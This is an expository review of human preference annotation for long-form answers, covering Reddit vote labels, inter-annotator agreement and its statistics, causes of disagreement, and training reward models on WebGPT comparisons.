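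Asking annotators for their reasons may add a lot of time or very little. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. Each choice took just under a minute, and talking through the reasons afterwards took about five minutes more. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared pairs of long responses to difficult prompts. Choosing a response took 419 seconds, and choosing one and marking the passages they liked and disliked took 455 seconds, 9% longer. Marking passages is probably quicker than explaining a choice aloud. More importantly, anyone who compares two long answers properly has already read them closely and thought about their strengths, so recording the reasons is little extra work.

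Researchers can also have annotators score each answer against a rubric, but this may be slower without being more accurate. *JudgmentBench* (2026) used texts produced at known levels of quality, such as excellent and good. Annotators who compared texts directly recovered the intended order better and faster than those who applied rubrics written by experts. If the better texts were also longer, length may explain part of this result, because people can favor longer texts.

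Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per judgment. At that rate, a million labels would cost $3.25 million, so datasets of that size need a cheaper source of preferences.

### Forum votes as labels

Online forums are a source of human preferences because their users have already voted on the answers. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues compiled, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums, including "Explain Like I'm Five", on subjects from cooking to law. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one.

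ELI5 chose its reference answers by score alone. This favors early comments, which more people see and can vote on. SHP therefore compares pairs of comments and labels one as preferred only if it was posted later and has the higher score. For example, if a comment from 9 a.m. has 40 points and one from noon has 55, the noon comment counts as preferred because it scored higher despite its late start. If the scores were reversed, the 9 a.m. comment's lead might be due to exposure, so SHP would exclude the pair.

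Because SHP requires the preferred comment to be the later of the two, an early start can't explain why it won. But this means the first comment in a thread can never be preferred, however good it is. Later commenters may also have improved on earlier replies, so a model trained on SHP might learn to favor features typical of late comments.

Some of the labels are also weak. SHP includes comments with a score of 2 or more, so a comment with 3 points can beat one with 2 because of a single vote. Its creators suggest training only on pairs in which the winner has at least twice the loser's score. On the cooking forum, a model trained on this smaller set predicted most preferences more accurately.

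Other biases remain regardless of the order of the comments. Reddit displays scores publicly, and a high score makes further upvotes more likely, so the votes aren't independent. Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. Votes also don't show that an answer is true, and most comments cite no sources, except on the history forum AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations. People who voted for one of the two comments may never have read the other.

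When experts in Xu and colleagues' study compared two Reddit answers, they chose the one with more votes 62% of the time on average, ranging from 40% in technology to 80% in history. Each field had only 5 to 10 pairs, and the pairs did not come from SHP. Still, the results suggest that votes contain some information about quality but are a poor substitute for an expert's choice.

Votes still supply most of the labels in the largest recent dataset. Jahan and colleagues took nearly all of their 1.3 million pairs from SHP-2, an expanded version of SHP that also covers Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their other two sources, Chatbot Arena and a collection from Xu and colleagues, had only about 50,000 pairs combined. Jahan and colleagues describe the whole dataset as human preference annotations, but no annotator directly compared the two answers in roughly 95% of the pairs.

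## How much annotators agree

A preference label is less useful if a second annotator would have chosen the other answer. Researchers therefore often give the same pairs of answers to two or more people and report how often their labels match. For long answers, the reported rates range from just over 50% to over 80%, but much of that variation comes from how researchers collected and counted the labels.

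Several of the figures come from studies of chatbot replies or especially hard questions. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) had people compare model answers to research questions with no single right answer. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the individual labels behind two datasets of chatbot replies, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what crowd workers read before they chose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat their choice after three days.

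| Study | Annotators | Answers | Tie allowed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1–3 experts per field | Reddit and GPT-3 answers | No | 80%; Fleiss' kappa 0.40 (economics) to 0.65 (history) |
| Nakano and colleagues | Trained contractors | Answers with sources | Yes, half credit against a choice | 73% |
| Rosset and colleagues | At least 3 per pair | Model answers to research questions | No | Fleiss' kappa 0.42 |
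| Fan and colleagues (*LFQA-E*) | 2 per pair, with relevant study | Human and model answers, with a reference | Yes | Cohen's kappa about 0.65 |
| Hwang and colleagues (ScholarQA-CS2) | 2 experts per pair | Research reports | Yes, no credit against a choice | 55.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues (MultiPref) | 4 per pair | Chatbot replies | Yes | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues (HelpSteer2) | 3–5 per pair | Chatbot replies, each scored 1–5 | Yes, as equal scores | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
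| de Langis and colleagues | 3 crowd workers per pair | Chatbot replies | No | Krippendorff's alpha 0.25 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 people, each against their earlier choice | Chatbot replies | Yes | 68.0% |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is corrected for chance and can be interpreted in much the same way. Hwang and colleagues also list the agreement reported for other benchmarks of research answers: 68% for OpenScholar, 68.4% for DeepResearch Bench, 84% for ResearchQA and a kappa of 0.87 for DeepResearchGym. The lowest and highest percentages, 55.0% and 84%, both come from experts comparing answers to research questions.

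People agree far more when the question is narrow. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use a stored user preference, two annotators first judged whether the preference applied to each of 400 situations, and they agreed on 99.25% of them (kappa 0.985). When the same annotators marked which of several replies were acceptable, they chose exactly the same set in only 62.0% of situations. Exact match is a strict test, since a single different mark counts as disagreement, but the drop is still large.

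### Credit for ties

Hwang and colleagues counted a disagreement when one expert called two reports equal and the other chose one. They report that agreement rises from 55.0% to 82.9% if these cases get half credit. The tie rule matters a great deal, but half credit can't produce an increase that large. The experts disagreed on 45% of the comparisons, so even if every disagreement involved a tie, half credit would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%.

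Hwang and colleagues may have reached 82.9% by giving full credit when one expert chose a report and the other called a tie. If so, these mixed cases made up 27.9% of comparisons, the experts chose opposite reports on only 17.1%, and half credit would give about 69%. If they instead left the mixed cases out of the calculation, half credit would give about 72%. Both results are close to the 73% that Nakano and colleagues calculated with half credit, so the tie rule probably explains most of the apparent 18-point gap between the two studies.

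Removing the tie option can raise or lower agreement. Suppose two annotators both find the answers equally good. With a tie option they agree, but if each has to guess, they agree only half the time. If one finds the answers equal and the other slightly prefers A, they disagree when ties are allowed and agree half the time when they aren't. Xu and colleagues measured 80% agreement using forced choices, but the same experts might have agreed more or less often on a form with ties.

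### Correction for chance

When two labels are equally common, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. The economics experts' kappa of 0.40 means they agreed on about 14 of their 20 pairs, and the physics experts' kappa of 0.50 means they agreed on only about one more. History's kappa of 0.65 is higher, but 20 pairs per field are too few to rank the fields reliably.

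Converting kappa to percent agreement depends on the number of labels. Rosset and colleagues' annotators used a six-step scale from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. If their kappa of 0.42 measures only whether they preferred the same answer, it corresponds to about 71% agreement. If it measures agreement on all six steps, they gave identical labels less than 71% of the time, though they may have agreed on the better answer more often than that.

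Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement in proportion to the square of the distance between the two labels. On a five-step scale, two annotators who prefer the same reply, one strongly and one slightly, are one step apart and receive a sixteenth of the maximum penalty. Two who slightly prefer different replies are two steps apart and receive a quarter of it. This is a sensible way to use the extra information about how strong preferences are, but MultiPref's 0.268 doesn't measure how often annotators picked the same winner.

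Chance correction can also put kappa near zero despite almost perfect agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. In another check in *PairPref*, one annotator accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of items, but this is also the agreement expected by chance when one annotator accepts everything, so kappa is exactly 0. *MARCH* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, reports 98.9% average agreement and a kappa of −0.006 for a quality check on its long answers. In both cases, the low kappa means only that there were too few exceptions to test whether annotators could recognize one. Preference studies usually avoid the problem by randomizing which answer appears first, which keeps the labels A and B about equally common.

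### Close answers and trained annotators

Annotators agree more when one answer is clearly better. Hwang and colleagues found 73.1% agreement on reports from their highest- and lowest-ranked systems, compared with 55.3% on reports from the top two. The study had 600 comparisons across 15 pairs of systems, so each figure is probably based on only about 40 comparisons, and the gap could be partly chance. But agreement was also higher for three systems of varied quality (64.1%) than for the three best (57.0%). Xu and colleagues likewise found that experts agreed more when comparing a highly upvoted Reddit answer with a less popular one than when comparing a Reddit answer with a model's.

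*LFQA-E* seems to contradict this pattern, since Fan and colleagues chose answers of similar quality and still report a kappa of about 0.65. But their annotators had a narrower task than deciding which answer is better overall. They picked out the key information in a reference answer, looked for similar statements in both answers, and chose the answer that covered more of it. They also had to reach 90% consistency on 35 trial items before they could start.

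Nakano and colleagues' contractors had training but no reference answer. The researchers completed about 100 comparisons, gave the same ones to every contractor, and monitored the results. Contractors agreed with researchers 74% of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with each other. Most of the disagreement is therefore unlikely to come from contractors misunderstanding the instructions.

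Higher agreement doesn't always mean better judgment. *JudgmentBench* cites earlier research in which raters may have agreed because they relied on the same superficial features. Instructions can have a similar effect, since annotators who closely follow the same incomplete reference answer will agree about what it leaves out.

Annotators can disagree even when the task is narrow. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), a product evaluation, medical experts marked whether answers stated particular claims. Their alpha was 0.53, below the minimum of 0.80 that the evaluators had set in advance. Alpha ranged from 0.75 for sepsis to 0.20 for immunology, although the immunology figure covers only 16 claims.

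### The limit on measured accuracy

When people disagree, even a perfect evaluator will fail to match some of their labels. A simple model gives an estimate of how many.

Suppose there are two labels, and each annotator independently gives the majority view with probability p. The majority here means most of the people who might have judged the pair, not most of the two or three who did. Two annotators agree if both give the majority view or neither does:

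agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For WebGPT's agreement of 0.73, p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2, or about 0.84. An evaluator that always chose the majority label would therefore match a single annotator about 84% of the time. This is higher than 73% because either of two annotators can depart from the majority, but the evaluator never does. The same calculation gives 89% for Xu and colleagues' experts. It gives 75% for de Langis and colleagues' crowd workers, if their alpha of 0.25 corresponds to about 62.5% agreement.

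An evaluator can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge. In the *Redpine Science* evaluation, two language-model judges averaged kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 with individual experts, while the experts averaged 0.48 with each other. The evaluation rightly describes this as alignment with a noisy panel rather than evidence that the models judge better than the experts.

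The 84% depends on several assumptions. The WebGPT labels included ties. Giving half credit when one annotator chose an answer and the other called a tie treats the tie like a coin toss, but two ties count as full agreement, so 73% isn't quite the quantity in the formula. The 84% also assumes that annotators judge independently. The five annotators in *MARCH* discussed ambiguous cases in calibration sessions and agreed unanimously on the correctness of the long answers they checked. People who had not attended those sessions might have agreed less.

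The assumption most likely to fail is that p is the same for every pair. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. Two annotators then agree on all of the first group and half of the second, which again gives 46 + 27 = 73%. But even an evaluator with complete information about people's views would match an annotator's choice only half the time on the second group, so it too scores 73%.

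These two cases mark the ends of the possible range. For each pair, let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 when opinion is evenly split and 1 when it is unanimous. Then:

agreement = (1 + average of d²) / 2

best possible accuracy = (1 + average of d) / 2

For a fixed average of d², the average of d is greatest when every pair has the same d and smallest when every d is either 0 or 1. With 73% agreement, the limit is therefore between 73% and 84%, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

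Disagreement seems to be concentrated on some pairs. Experts agreed less about close systems than about distinct ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones, though with only 75 comparisons the difference could be chance. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where every label was a tie or only a slight preference. Those figures alone don't show that disagreement is concentrated, because if four annotators each gave the majority view with probability 0.84 on every pair, about half of all pairs would have at least one dissenter. Stronger evidence is that in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other.

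Whether more annotators would help also depends on how concentrated the disagreement is. If p is 0.84 on every pair, the majority of three annotators matches the true majority view 93% of the time, so the limit rises from 84% to 93%. If people are evenly split on 54% of pairs, a vote of three on those pairs is still a coin toss, and the limit stays at 73%.

Researchers can also raise the limit by removing difficult pairs. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on strong preferences. Evaluators will score higher on such data, partly because it excludes pairs that people find hard to judge.

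Disagreement doesn't explain all the errors of the evaluators that Xu and colleagues tested. It limits accuracy on their expert pairs to between 80% and 89%, but the best evaluator reached 69%. On the WebGPT pairs, the best scores were 61% and 62%, well below the low end of the limit, 73%. Three new human annotators with doctorates matched the labels in Fan and colleagues' *LFQA-E* 79.9% of the time on average.

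### Agreement on longer answers

Longer answers take more effort to compare, so annotators might agree less about them. None of the LFQA studies in the table tests this directly by reporting agreement on preference pairs at different answer lengths. In Xu and colleagues' data, history had both the longest human answers and the highest kappa, but it also had the largest difference in length between human and model answers, which may have made the choice easier.

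Studies of other kinds of text give mixed results on whether annotators agree less about longer texts. In *The Next Chapter* (2023), crowd workers rating stories agreed most on a set of five-sentence stories and least on a set of stories with over 20 sentences, though the sets also differed in content. *Online Versus Offline NMT Quality* (2020) reports that annotators marking translation errors agreed less on longer passages. But in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), where annotators rated how subjective 1,000 texts were, disagreement correlated only weakly with length.

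Agreement may stay high on long texts because annotators read them less carefully. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Outputs* (2021) compares the 2019 and 2020 editions of a translation contest. In 2019, when annotators saw long documents without aligned sentences, agreement leveled off as documents grew longer and ended up higher than in 2020. The time they spent also stopped increasing after about 20 segments. The paper suggests that annotators shown so much text at once defaulted to safe, similar scores.

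The crowd workers in de Langis and colleagues' study also skipped more words towards the end of a reply, especially in the one they rejected. They had to move the mouse over blurred text to reveal it. Pairs of workers who disagreed read more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word against 315) but covered almost the same share of the text. The replies averaged only about 136 words, and the researchers excluded the longest tenth of the items.

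*DeepRepoQA* (2026), which covers questions about software code, breaks results down by answer length, but it compares people with language-model judges, not with each other. The correlation between human and model scores was 0.983 for answers under 100 words and 0.919 for those over 300. A direct test of how length affects annotator agreement in LFQA would need pairs of short answers and pairs of long answers to the same questions, with similar differences in quality within the pairs, and at least two people judging each pair.

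## Why annotators disagree

Two annotators may choose different answers because one of them made a mistake, because they care about different qualities, or because they understood the question differently. These causes have different remedies, but an agreement rate does not distinguish between them.

A mistake is a choice the annotator would change after learning what they had missed. Someone who doesn't know that blood thinners can't break down clots may prefer an answer that says they can. More time, a good reference answer or more knowledge of the subject should remove disagreements caused by mistakes. Experts can make such mistakes too, since Hwang and colleagues found that the depth of an expert's knowledge affected how they judged research reports.

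Annotators may also see the same strengths and faults but weigh them differently. Suppose answer A scores 9 out of 10 for factuality and 5 for completeness, while answer B scores 6 and 9. Each annotator multiplies the scores by their own weights and chooses the answer with the higher total.

| Weight on factuality | Weight on completeness | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
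| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 8.1 | B |

The totals are equal when factuality has a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57. Annotators who give it more weight than that choose A, and those who give it less choose B. They already agree on all four scores, so more time won't help, but setting the weights in the instructions or asking for a separate verdict on each quality would.

Different weights can change the choice only if each answer is better at something. If B also scored 9 for factuality, anyone who cared at all about completeness would choose it. A mistake is therefore easy to confuse with a difference in weights. An annotator with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 who overlooks B's errors and gives it 9 for factuality will choose B, as will someone who cares mainly about completeness.

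Xu and colleagues describe two physics experts who compared answers about how a speaker can vibrate at several frequencies at once. One answer likened sound to waves meeting in the ocean. One expert rejected it as less accurate because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The other chose it because the comparison made the explanation easier to understand. Xu and colleagues attribute this to different values and insist that such disagreement doesn't mean one of the experts failed. That is plausible, but the second expert's published comment doesn't mention the objection, so that expert may not have thought of it. Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons. In another example, two biology experts chose the same answer about how sperm come to carry an X or a Y chromosome, one for its example and the other for its detail and flow.

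Annotators may disagree because they imagine different people asking the question. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit many people but not someone with high blood pressure. Annotators can also interpret the instructions differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

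| Cause | Effect of more time or a reference | Effect of details about the asker | If the same person judges again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Should reduce disagreement | Little | A slip may disappear, but a false belief will persist |
| Different weights | Little | Some, if the details show what the asker values | Usually the same choice |
| Different readings | Little, unless the reference settles the meaning | Should reduce disagreement | Usually the same choice |

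### Asking the same person again

Most preference datasets contain one choice per annotator per pair. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that such data can't be used to separate lasting disagreement from noise if annotators must pick an answer and their labels are anonymous. If the labels on a pair are evenly split, every annotator may be wavering, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or everyone may consider the answers equal and be guessing. All three cases produce the same data, however many people take part.

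Asking annotators to judge the same pair again separates the firm split from the other two cases. If half the annotators firmly prefer each answer, two different annotators disagree 50% of the time, but nobody changes their own choice. If everyone wavers or guesses, annotators disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices 50% of the time. The gap between these two rates therefore measures lasting disagreement. Allowing annotators to abstain or declare a tie then separates guessing from wavering. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data, and it assumes that repeat judgments are independent. Real annotators may remember their first choice and stick to it, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are.

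Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own judgments 68.0% of the time, which suggests that noise is substantial. They were judging replies to their own questions, so confusion about the asker is unlikely to explain the changes. A move from a preference to "about the same" also counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. Each person judged different pairs, so the study has no rate of disagreement between people to compare with this one.

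Even if annotators repeated every judgment, the results wouldn't separate all the causes of disagreement. Someone who wrongly believes that blood thinners dissolve clots will make the same mistake every time, and a repeated choice may reflect either how the person weighs different qualities of an answer or how they read the question. Researchers therefore also need to study the reasons for disagreement, or change the task and see whether people then agree.

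### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement in the answers themselves, analyzing about 10,000 pairs of chatbot replies from MultiPref and 12,000 from HelpSteer2. MultiPref's annotators had marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's annotators had scored each reply from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They classed a pair as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged, as mentioned earlier.

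The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they could apply the list consistently. The final list has ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Category | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
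| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | Comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False, broken or otherwise faulty output | 14% | 24% |

Annotators can disagree over verbosity. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace was the better gift, one reply was 356 words long and the other was 53. They can also disagree when a prompt is underspecified. When a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one reply described the server's strengths, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. The user could have wanted either. Replies can also differ in complexity, which makes them suit readers with different backgrounds. For example, only one of two explanations of Schrödinger's cat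 mentions the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics.

Disagreement over a pair of answers can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. They criticize standard reward models for predicting a clear winner even on pairs where annotators disagree.

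The results fit the idea that weights and readings matter, but they don't measure how much disagreement each one causes. The researchers coded the causes themselves and agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Two long replies nearly always differ in length or format, so a coder could find a difference that plausibly explained the disagreement even when an annotator had stopped paying attention. The sample contained only pairs on which annotators disagreed, so it can't show whether such differences are less common in pairs on which they agreed.

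The "errors" category in Zhang and colleagues' analysis covers faults in the replies, so it doesn't measure annotators' mistakes. Some annotators may have missed a fault, while others may have seen it and considered it minor. Annotators' mistakes that were unrelated to a fault in a reply would not appear in the category. However, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites the analysis as evidence that fewer than 25% of disagreements should be attributed purely to annotation error.

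These datasets also consist of general assistant prompts, including role-play, poems and requests that a chatbot might refuse. When people ask for explanations, taste in poetry and styles of refusal will matter less, but verbosity, complexity and underspecification are more likely to still cause disagreement. *LongRecall* (2025), which examines disagreements about expert-level answers, describes similar disputes about scope and how much coverage is enough. In one case, a reference answer on economics covered investment and jobs, while the answer under review discussed market access and uncertainty. Human evaluators accepted the broader answer, but language models did not.

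### Adding details about the asker

If annotators disagree because they interpret a prompt differently, telling them all who is asking and why should reduce the disagreement. Malaviya and colleagues tested this. They began with 3,580 prompts from five datasets. GPT-4o classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as incomplete, with some prompts in more than one group. They kept the 1,881 prompts that three language models all labelled as needing more context.

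The models then wrote follow-up questions and possible answers for each prompt. For a prompt about a five-day trip to Switzerland, they asked about the budget, preferred activities and travel companions. Selecting one answer to each question gave a consistent description of an imaginary asker. People who checked a sample of the follow-up questions considered about 76% of them important.

Malaviya and colleagues compared three pairs of 2024 systems under three conditions. Neither the systems nor the judges received any details in the first condition, only the judges did in the second, and both did in the third. For each pair of systems and each condition, three people judged the replies to each of 100 questions. The table shows the judges' agreement and the results by majority vote, leaving out questions with no majority.

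| Systems | Who received details | Agreement | First system preferred | Second system preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | Nobody | 70.7% | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| | Judges | 75.0% | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| | Systems and judges | 76.0% | 53% | 33% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | Nobody | 66.0% | 59% | 38% | 4% |
| | Judges | 71.3% | 46% | 36% | 18% |
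| | Systems and judges | 74.7% | 56% | 24% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | Nobody | 71.3% | 39% | 54% | 7% |
| | Judges | 74.0% | 37% | 50% | 13% |
| | Systems and judges | 74.3% | 49% | 34% | 16% |

Agreement rose in all six comparisons with the no-details condition, by 2.7 to 8.7 points. Only the largest increase, for Claude and Llama when both systems and judges had the details, was statistically significant. Agreement among language-model judges rose by 2.7 to 10.9 points, and every increase was statistically significant.

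The agreement figures overstate how much the annotators agreed. Malaviya and colleagues calculated the share of judgments that matched the majority of the same three people, so a two-to-one split counts as 67%. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, or 63% if they could also choose a tie. Agreement without the details may therefore have been little better than chance. The figures also can't be compared with ordinary agreement between pairs of annotators.

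The details may not explain all of the increase in agreement. Judges who received them had to check whether each reply met each of the asker's needs before giving an overall preference. This checklist probably made them read more carefully and apply similar criteria. Some details also specified the desired length, format or technical level, which could help judges agree on how much each quality mattered as well as on what the question meant. Malaviya and colleagues report that judges with the details cited surface features such as style to justify their choices less often, by about 5 to 7 percentage points.

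People reversed their overall preference for two of the three pairs of systems, but only when the systems, as well as the judges, had details about the asker and could adapt their replies. The reversal therefore partly reflects how well the systems used those details. When only the judges had the details, people kept the same order for every pair, while language models reversed all three. Each human result covers only about 80 to 93 questions, so the narrower leads are uncertain.

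Ties became more common when the systems and the judges both had the details. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people often had no clear preference once both replies met the asker's needs.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) provides further evidence that missing information contributes to disagreement. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, physicians marked whether a model's reply met a given criterion. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing. The rate was 13.4% for cases with medical uncertainty alone, almost the same as the 13.2% for cases with neither problem. Physicians can evidently agree that a reply handles a medical question well even when the answer is uncertain.

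However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The conversations with missing context may also have been harder in other ways. Nobody tested this by adding the context and asking the physicians again. Both studies suggest that better questions would remove some disagreement, but probably not most of it.

### The case for averaging

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label, such as variation from inattention or unclear guidelines. If annotators make mistakes independently and each is usually right, a majority vote will cancel many of the mistakes. Recording every mistake as a separate point of view would make the data worse.

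The best evidence for this position is that the same person can judge the same case differently the second time. Besides the repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. They repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category, only 53% of the time. HealthBench's physicians never judged a case twice, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement would have disappeared on a second look.

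Averaging can also be reasonable when the disagreement is real, because a system often has to give one answer without any information about the reader. If 60% of likely readers put factuality first and 40% put completeness first, an answer that suits the 60% is a sensible default. But the majority vote depends on which group was asked. A different group could reverse it, and asking more people from the same group would only measure that group's preference more precisely.

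Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many labels contain noise but dispute that averaging removes it. They draw on survey research since the 1960s, which found that people often answer questions they have no settled opinion on. Some form a preference on the spot, based on whatever they notice. If the wording or order of the options pushes many people in the same direction, averaging won't cancel their errors.

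Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed two datasets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed whether the majority judged something harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors alone would be unlikely to cause such a shift, but some of it may come from losing a group with different views. Ratings of harm are also more contentious than ratings of most explanations, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

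### The case for keeping disagreement

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* argues that researchers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the diversity of human values. ("Selbstzweck" is German for "an end in itself.") The paper accepts that misclicks and misunderstood instructions are errors to be reduced. It asks developers to release each annotator's labels instead of only an average, as HelpSteer2's creators now do. When a single decision is unavoidable, it recommends following the example of courts, which issue one ruling by majority vote but publish the dissenting opinions.

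In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what is lost when only one reply is chosen as the best. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge replies to 107 prompts about local social and cultural questions. Three people saw each prompt with its three replies, and they could accept as many replies as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to a majority, so choosing only the most accepted one would have hidden at least one other that most of them also accepted.

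This result shows that an answer can lose a comparison and still be acceptable, but it doesn't show that the participants had different cultural perspectives. They accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved replies.

Evidence that disagreement clusters on certain items also supports keeping it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that language models disagreed with people, and with each other, most often on the texts people disagreed about. Random mistakes would be spread more evenly, so the paper attributes much of this disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. But difficult texts also cause more mistakes. A subtle factual error could divide both people and models, even though only one side was right. Also, the study was about text labeling, where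 the categories are usually narrower than "the better answer".

For long-form answers, the strongest direct evidence of lasting differences between annotators is the experts' written explanations, but Xu and colleagues published only a few cases of two experts explaining opposite choices. They also note that the human evaluation data they took from Krishna and colleagues and from Nakano and colleagues has only one label per pair, so releasing the individual labels would reveal nothing about disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeat judgments on a subset of pairs, which is cheaper than relabeling everything.

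## Training a reward model on preferences between long answers

Whatever lies behind a disagreement, developers usually give the reward model a single label for each pair. One training step works as follows:

1. The model reads the question with each answer in turn and scores both answers.
2. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference into P, the predicted probability of the choice that people actually made.
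3. The training program calculates the loss, −log P, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it.

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 3, P is about 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. If training reverses the two scores, P rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. Training raises the preferred score relative to the rejected one with a strength proportional to 1 − P, so a misranked pair has more influence than a correctly ranked one.

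The label doesn't record why the annotator chose an answer, so the model can reduce the loss in more than one way. If the preferred answer about baldness is both more accurate and 50 words longer, the model can learn to reward accuracy or length, and length is much easier to detect.

### Early models trained on WebGPT comparisons

Nakano and colleagues built their reward model from a version of GPT-3 that they had already trained to imitate people browsing the web and writing answers. The reward model took the question, the answer and the answer's references as input. They used about 16,000 comparisons for training and the other 5,500 for evaluation. They treated a tie as half a preference for each answer, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

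Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, while doubling the size of the model raised it by only 0.4 points. If the trend continued, raising accuracy by ten more points would take about 47 times as many comparisons.

When the reward model chose the best of 64 answers, people preferred the result to a single answer from the same system 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning on the same reward model, the figure was only 58%, and combining the two methods added little to best-of-64 sampling. A reward model that misjudges many close pairs can still help in this way, because some of the 64 answers will probably be plainly worse than others.

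OpenAI did not release that reward model, so Xu and colleagues trained two of their own on 70% of the public WebGPT comparisons, leaving out ties. One was Longformer, a small language model built for long inputs, which scored each answer separately. The other was a GPT-3 model with about 6 billion parameters, which took both answers together as input and predicted which was better. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each model chose the preferred answer.

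| Pairs | Longer answer | Longformer | Longformer with sources | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged by experts | 68 | 67 | – | 69 |
| WebGPT, human against model | 52 | 62 | 60 | 55 |
| WebGPT, model against model | 57 | 59 | 61 | 59 |
| Krishna and colleagues, human against model | 61 | 60 | – | 60 |
| Krishna and colleagues, model against model | 48 | 62 | – | 51 |

On the expert pairs, neither model did meaningfully better than choosing the longer answer. Longformer must have learned something besides length, because it scored 62% on the last set, where length was no help. But 59% to 61% on pairs of WebGPT answers is low, given that the models were trained on thousands of careful comparisons, mostly between such answers.

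### Training pairs built from principles

Rosset and colleagues tried to make the reason for each preference clearer by choosing the pairs differently. They began with 905,000 Stack Exchange questions and a reward model trained only on the site's votes. The reward model gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly, and on average it scored ChatGPT answers based on relevant search results below human answers to a different question.

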